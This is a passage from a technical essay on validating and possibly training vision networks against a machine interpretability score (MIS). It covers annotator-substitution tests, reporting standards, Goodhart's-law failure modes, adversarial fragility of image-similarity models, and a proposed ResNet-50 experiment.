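Correcting the machine score still requires human raters. Researchers who want to know whether a model can replace the raters can use a statistical test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed one for language models that label data. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one person at a time and compare how well that person and the model each agree with the others. The model beats that person if it agrees significantly better after the researchers slightly lower the person's score to reflect the higher cost of human work. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

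The test assumes that the same people label every item, but an IMI rater saw only 40 of a model's 840 tasks. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human answers per item, replace one with the machine's answer, and measure how much agreement changes. The machine passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that disagreement rises by less than 10%. They say about 100 items are often enough, but recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

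When applied to single forced-choice answers, this test could pass a machine whose scores don't show which units people understand. If people are right 83% of the time, two of them agree on about 72% of tasks. A machine that was always right would agree with a person on 83% of tasks, so it would raise the agreement and pass. But it would give every unit a perfect score, whether or not people understood that unit. For studies of disagreement itself, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a machine if it raises agreement too much.

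Testing scores for whole units would be better. One could divide each IMI unit's thirty answers into three groups of ten, compute a score from each group, and replace one score with the MIS. With a spread of 0.14 in the HIS, the scores from two groups should correlate at about 0.55, and the MIS should correlate with either at about 0.67. The MIS would therefore probably pass as a substitute for ten answers per unit.

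The machine score would still need correcting if it passed. A bias of 0.02 hardly affects agreement when units differ by 0.14, but it could reverse the order of two models. A pass also applies only to the kind of data tested. Omar and colleagues tested language models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and the results depended heavily on the dataset. A pass on IMI would be weak evidence that the score works for sparse autoencoder features.

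### What to report

A paper that uses the MIS should report enough for readers to recompute the score and judge its errors:

- the similarity model, the number of tasks and explanation images, the type of explanation, and the value of α, including whether it multiplies or divides;
- the photographs used, how extreme the queries are, how the code breaks ties between equal activations, and how many constant units the authors left out;
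- the number of human-rated units for each model, how the authors drew them, and how many answers they collected and rejected;
- the machine average, the average gap and the corrected average for each model, with standard errors;
- the correlation between the MIS and the HIS within each model, together with the number of answers per unit, since fewer answers lower the correlation even if the machine score is equally good.

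If the authors used the MIS to choose or train a model, they should collect the human sample afterward. Authors without their own human sample can cite the validation on IMI, but should say which of their architectures and unit types IMI doesn't cover.

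## Would training models to score higher make them easier to understand?

Researchers can use a score that takes under an hour to compute for a whole network to rank finished networks, and they could also train new networks to score higher. Larger models hadn't brought more interpretable units, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who created the IMI dataset, hoped that an automatic measure would let researchers optimize for them explicitly. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, who introduced the MIS, open their abstract with "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". They end the paper by calling for a differentiable approximation of the MIS, which could guide training.

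They also warn that researchers might start to optimize metrics that never fully match human judgments, and so design models that "ace our metric" while people still can't follow how those models reach their decisions.

Apparently no published experiment has trained an image model on the MIS, so the evidence for both the hope and the warning is indirect. It comes from how the score works, related experiments and the theory of optimizing a proxy.

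### The case for training on the score

Two networks might classify photographs equally well with very different units. Ordinary training doesn't favor the one that people find easier to interpret, so adding a small bonus for interpretable units might produce that network with little loss of accuracy. Scores also seem to have room to rise, since many models have a group of units that score near chance, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) raised the average MIS of one ResNet-50 layer even though its training didn't use the MIS.

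Researchers disagree about whether making units more monosemantic hurts a model's performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one team that improved a model's performance by making its units less monosemantic and another that found that monosemanticity rises with a model's capacity. It also cites experiments on toy models in which adding neurons to each layer made the neurons less polysemantic but required more computing.

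### Why the MIS can't guide training directly

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change an objective, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. This doesn't work with the MIS, because a unit's activations only determine how the photographs rank. The formula then compares the photographs themselves, which never change. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the top and bottom 200 photographs in place, so the score stays exactly the same, but occasionally two photographs swap places and the score jumps.

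The ranking also requires all of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs, while a training step might use a batch of about a thousand. Repeating the ranking at each step would mean processing more than a thousand times as many photographs. Ranking only the batch is a poor substitute, because only about one batch in seven contains any of a given unit's top 200 photographs. The ten strongest in a batch of a thousand are only the top 1%, and people already did much worse on queries at that level.

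One way around the first obstacle is to replace the sharp cutoff with weights that rise smoothly with the activation:

*wᵢ* = exp(*aᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*aⱼ*/*T*)

Here *aᵢ* is the unit's activation for photograph *i*, and *T* is a constant. A smaller *T* concentrates the weight on the top photographs. The same formula with −*a* gives the weights for the weakly activating end. Let *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ be the averages of the photographs' DreamSim arrows under the two sets of weights. If queries and explanation images both follow these weights, the average of Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ becomes

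‖*m*⁺ − *m*⁻‖²

This number is large when the photographs at each end look like one another but differ from those at the other end. Every activation now affects it a little, so gradient descent can increase it. Training would strengthen a unit's response to photographs that fit its theme and weaken its response to strongly activating photographs that don't.

The smooth version can also be inflated. If a unit responds far more strongly to one photograph than to any other, that photograph gets nearly all the weight, and its perfect similarity to itself produces a high score. The calculation would have to leave out self-comparisons and also cap each photograph's weight, because otherwise two near-duplicates would be enough for a high score. The MonoSemanticity score of Pach and colleagues already uses smooth weights, so it could serve as a training objective for SAEs with little change, but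 near-duplicates can inflate it too.

To avoid ranking all the photographs at every step, a program could keep a list of the photographs that activate each unit most and least, and update it as photographs pass through the network. At each step it could then pick eight units at random, take twenty of the most activating and twenty of the least activating photographs for each, and compute the smooth score on those. This would add 320 photographs to a batch of a thousand. The program could use DreamSim's stored features throughout.

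Such a program looks feasible, and the harder problem is whether a higher score would still mean the same thing afterward.

### Choosing units and changing them

A researcher can also use the MIS without training, by picking the units in existing networks that score highest. We can estimate how well this should work from the correlation between the MIS and human scores. If both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.80, units two standard deviations above average on the MIS should be about 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average on human scores.

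Real units can't be that far above average, because neither score can exceed 1. If both scores have a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.14, a unit with an MIS of 0.99 is 1.14 standard deviations above average, and its expected human score is 0.96. Units can be further below average than above it. A unit with an MIS of 0.55 would be two standard deviations below average, and its expected human score would be 0.61.

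Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this shortfall regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law comes from economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The regressional form is the mildest and most general. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors that raise the proxy. This happens with every imperfect proxy, but one can allow for it by expecting 1.6 instead of 2, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat.

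Stricter selection on a proxy keeps improving the goal as long as the proxy's errors are well behaved. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model the proxy as the goal plus an error and study what happens as the required proxy value rises. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising, although its correlation with the proxy among the selected cases falls toward zero. For example, when the overall correlation is 0.80, the correlation is only 0.41 among cases more than two standard deviations above average on the proxy. Those cases still average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the goal.

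The result changes if very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low. The highest proxy values then come mostly from errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi prove for one such case that the expected value of the goal falls toward its minimum as selection gets stricter. Their theorems concern scores without an upper limit, so they don't apply directly to the MIS, which has a maximum of 1. But it still matters whether units usually score near 1 because people can interpret them or because the score is wrong. In existing networks, people did well on the units that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel picked for scores around 0.99, which is reassuring.

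Training changes which units exist, so the earlier answer no longer applies. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three more ways a proxy can fail, and each has a counterpart here.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to a region where the old relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Researchers have checked the MIS only on networks that weren't trained to score well on it. Some units already score 0.99, but a network in which nearly every unit did so would be new. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply.

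Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on a proxy breaks its link with the goal. For example, changing students' grades doesn't improve their knowledge. In ordinary networks, a unit's top photographs usually look alike because the unit responds to something recognizable, which also helps people sort them. Training on the MIS rewards any change in the network that makes the photographs more similar, even if the unit doesn't respond to anything recognizable.

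In adversarial Goodhart, someone with their own aims games the measure. If customers or regulators rewarded a high MIS, developers could choose the layers, photographs and treatment of ties that give the highest score, even if no one trained a model on it.

### How the score could rise without more understanding

The most obvious way for training to raise the score without making a model easier to understand is through simpler features. A unit that responds to blue is easy to sort and describe, but a network can't tell dog breeds apart by color alone, so it still needs more complex features elsewhere. The MIS average counts all units equally. If 500 of a layer's 2,000 units do most of the classifying and average 0.80, while the other 1,500 respond to colors and average 0.98, the layer's average is 0.935, higher than that of any of the 835 models. The complex features could also end up in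 the first and last layers, which the survey leaves out. An untrained ResNet-50 scores above chance, apparently through color, and its score peaked after one epoch of training, which is indirect evidence that simpler features could raise the score.

Duplicate units would also raise the average, because every copy counts separately, as in DenseNet-201, and nothing in the smooth formula encourages units to differ. The classification objective would limit duplication somewhat, because a network needs varied features to distinguish a thousand classes. It seems that no one has tested whether training on the score would produce more duplicates.

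Training could also make units easier to understand only at their extreme activations, which are all the MIS covers. A unit might respond most strongly to 200 pictures of lemons while its ordinary activations depend on something unrelated. Even in networks not trained to score higher, people do much worse on slightly less extreme queries. The photographs also come from the network's training set, so the network could learn the right responses to them without responding the same way to new ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also cite a 2023 demonstration by Robert Geirhos and colleagues that feature visualizations can mislead people about a unit. It concerned synthetic images, and there seems to be no similar test with photographs.

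Training could raise scores more easily through the negative images. If they all shared one theme, every unit in a layer would score high by elimination. Colin and colleagues showed that people can use elimination too, so the human scores would probably rise as well.

All of these changes could raise the HIS as well as the MIS, because they make the sorting task easier. A network trained on perfect human scores might therefore make them too. Errors in the similarity model, however, raise only the MIS.

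### How easily can similarity models be fooled?

Small changes to an image can fool image-similarity models very easily. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) took the image triplets used to train DreamSim on human judgments and slightly altered the pixels of the reference image, using an algorithm to search for the most damaging change. The table shows how often each model still agreed with people.

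| Size of the change | DreamSim | DINO alone | LipSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 94.5% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 19.3% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 6.4% | 61.8% |

The sizes measure the total change across the picture. Spread evenly over 224 × 224 pixels, a change of size 2 shifts each color value by about 1.3 steps on a scale of 255, which nobody would notice. Guessing would give 50%, so at this size the attack reverses nearly all of DreamSim's choices. In another test on 500 ImageNet photographs, changes of size 1 lowered the average similarity between a photograph and its altered copy from 1 to about 0.4. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) also found that imperceptible changes often reverse similarity models' judgments without changing people's.

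As a remedy, Ghazanfari and colleagues propose LipSim, a network trained to imitate DreamSim with the constraint that its similarity score for two images can't change by more than the size of the change in the pixels. LipSim is much harder to fool but agrees with people less often on unaltered images.

These attacks don't directly apply to training on the MIS with photographs, because training can only change which photographs activate a unit most, not the photographs' pixels. To exploit DreamSim's errors, training would have to make a unit respond most to groups of real photographs that DreamSim rates as alike and people don't.

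The overrated units in IMI suggest that such groups exist. Filus and Pokuciński show another case, using the MonoSemanticity score with DINOv3 as the encoder. A unit whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food scored higher than one whose top images mixed only islands and musical instruments. Nobody had trained these units on the score. Gradient descent would change thousands of units at once in whatever way raises the score, so it would probably exploit more such errors, but the number of these errors is unknown.

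The danger is greater when the explanation images are feature visualizations. Their pixels depend on the network's weights, so training could alter them to exploit DreamSim, much as the attacks do. A researcher who wants to train on the MIS should therefore start with photographs.

### What related experiments suggest

The closest published experiment is in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It starts with a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes by a method that yields both monosemantic and polysemantic units. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 16,384 features, 16 of them active at a time, to reproduce this network's activations. In some SAEs, they gave extra weight to units with high semantic consistency, which measures how often the images that activate a unit belong to the same class. The features of these SAEs were notably more consistent than those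 of SAEs that weighted all units equally.

This shows that using a measure of interpretability in training can raise scores on that measure. But the same measure was used to set the weights and evaluate the outcome, so the higher scores don't show that people would understand the features better. The ResNet-18 also didn't change. Training the SAEs gave more weight to reproducing units that were already consistent, which is closer to choosing units than to changing them.

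Colin and colleagues recommend training instead for the two properties that were associated with interpretable features in their six models, local activations and human-like broad categories. One of their suggestions is to train on human odd-one-out judgments. They cite DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, as an encouraging example. People located its features better than DINOv2's. This is weak evidence that the objective helped, because the two DINO models also differ in other ways, and people located CLIP's features as well as DINOv3's even though CLIP was trained without such an objective.

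Locality and broad categories are also proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them as much as to the MIS. A feature can be confined to a tiny area and still mean nothing to people. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies so that their errors partly cancel, but this works only if the errors are different. An average of several scores that all compare a unit's top photographs would still miss what the unit does at ordinary activations.

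### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would train the same network with and without the score and ask people about both. ResNet-50 is a good candidate because so much is known about its units. The experiment needs three versions:

- an ordinary ResNet-50;
- one with the smooth MIS added to its training objective;
- one with the same addition, but with DreamSim's features shuffled among the photographs, so that the extra term is there but has no visual meaning.

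The shuffled version shows whether any added objective would have had the same effect. Training each of the three versions from three random starting points produces nine networks.

The two networks have to be equally accurate, because less accurate networks tend to have a higher MIS anyway. The researchers could weaken the added term until the network classifies about as well as the ordinary one. If that isn't possible, they could compare it with an ordinary network whose training they stopped early, at the same accuracy. They should also set aside a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs before training and build all tests from those, so that no network can do well by having learned the test photographs.

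Three answers on each of 1,000 randomly drawn units are enough to estimate a network's average human score. A pilot study by Colin and colleagues supports this design. It found that testing more features mattered more for a stable estimate of a model's score than repeating the test on each feature. With this design, the standard error is about 0.0076 per network and 0.006 for the difference between two versions, plus any variation between starting points. Nine networks would cost about $3,400 at the rate used in the GoogLeNet estimate.

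Suppose the added term raises the average MIS from 0.86 to 0.94. If the relation found in IMI still holds, the human score should rise by roughly 0.8 times as much, or 0.06, which is ten times the standard error. If the human score hardly changes, the MIS gain comes from DreamSim's errors. The correlation between the two scores within the trained network is a less reliable sign. It would fall even if the human score rose as expected, because most units would have nearly the same high MIS.

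A higher human score wouldn't be enough to show that training had made the networks easier to understand, because simpler features, duplicate units or more consistent images at the extremes of a unit's activation could also raise it. The same networks therefore need further measurements.

| Measurement | Result if people understand the network better | Result that would point to another cause |
|---|---|---|
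| Human scores on the standard task | Rise by about 0.06 | No rise: errors of DreamSim |
| MIS computed with DISTS | Rises as well | No rise: errors of DreamSim |
| Human scores on queries with half the unit's top activation | Rise | No rise: tidy extremes |
| Human scores with middle-ranked photographs in place of the positive ones | No change | Rise: a shared negative theme |
| Overlap between different units' top photographs | No change | Rise: duplicate units |
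| Loss of accuracy after switching off the higher-scoring half of the units | No change | Smaller loss: simple units that do little work |
| Locating and describing features | Improves | No improvement: easier sorting only |

DISTS is a better second similarity model than LipSim for this purpose, even though it matches human scores less well than DreamSim. LipSim was trained to imitate DreamSim and then trained on the same human judgments, so it probably shares many of DreamSim's errors on real photographs. DISTS differs from DreamSim in both its network and its training.

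The overlap between units' top 200 photographs is a simple measure of diversity. Two unrelated units would have only about a 3% chance of sharing any of these photographs, so a pair that shares 100 is almost certainly a duplicate. Overlap misses units that respond to the same thing in different photographs, which AutoPsych's diversity task is meant to detect.

The best measure of the descriptions is whether different people describe a feature the same way. Colin and colleagues' nameability score relies on CLIP, which is also part of DreamSim, so training on DreamSim could raise the score without making features easier to name.

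The researchers could repeat the experiment with a weaker and a stronger added term. The ratings would cost about 1,100 dollars for each extra set of three networks. The human scores might follow the MIS up to some strength and then level off or fall. Training would then be useful up to that point, and finding it would require human ratings.
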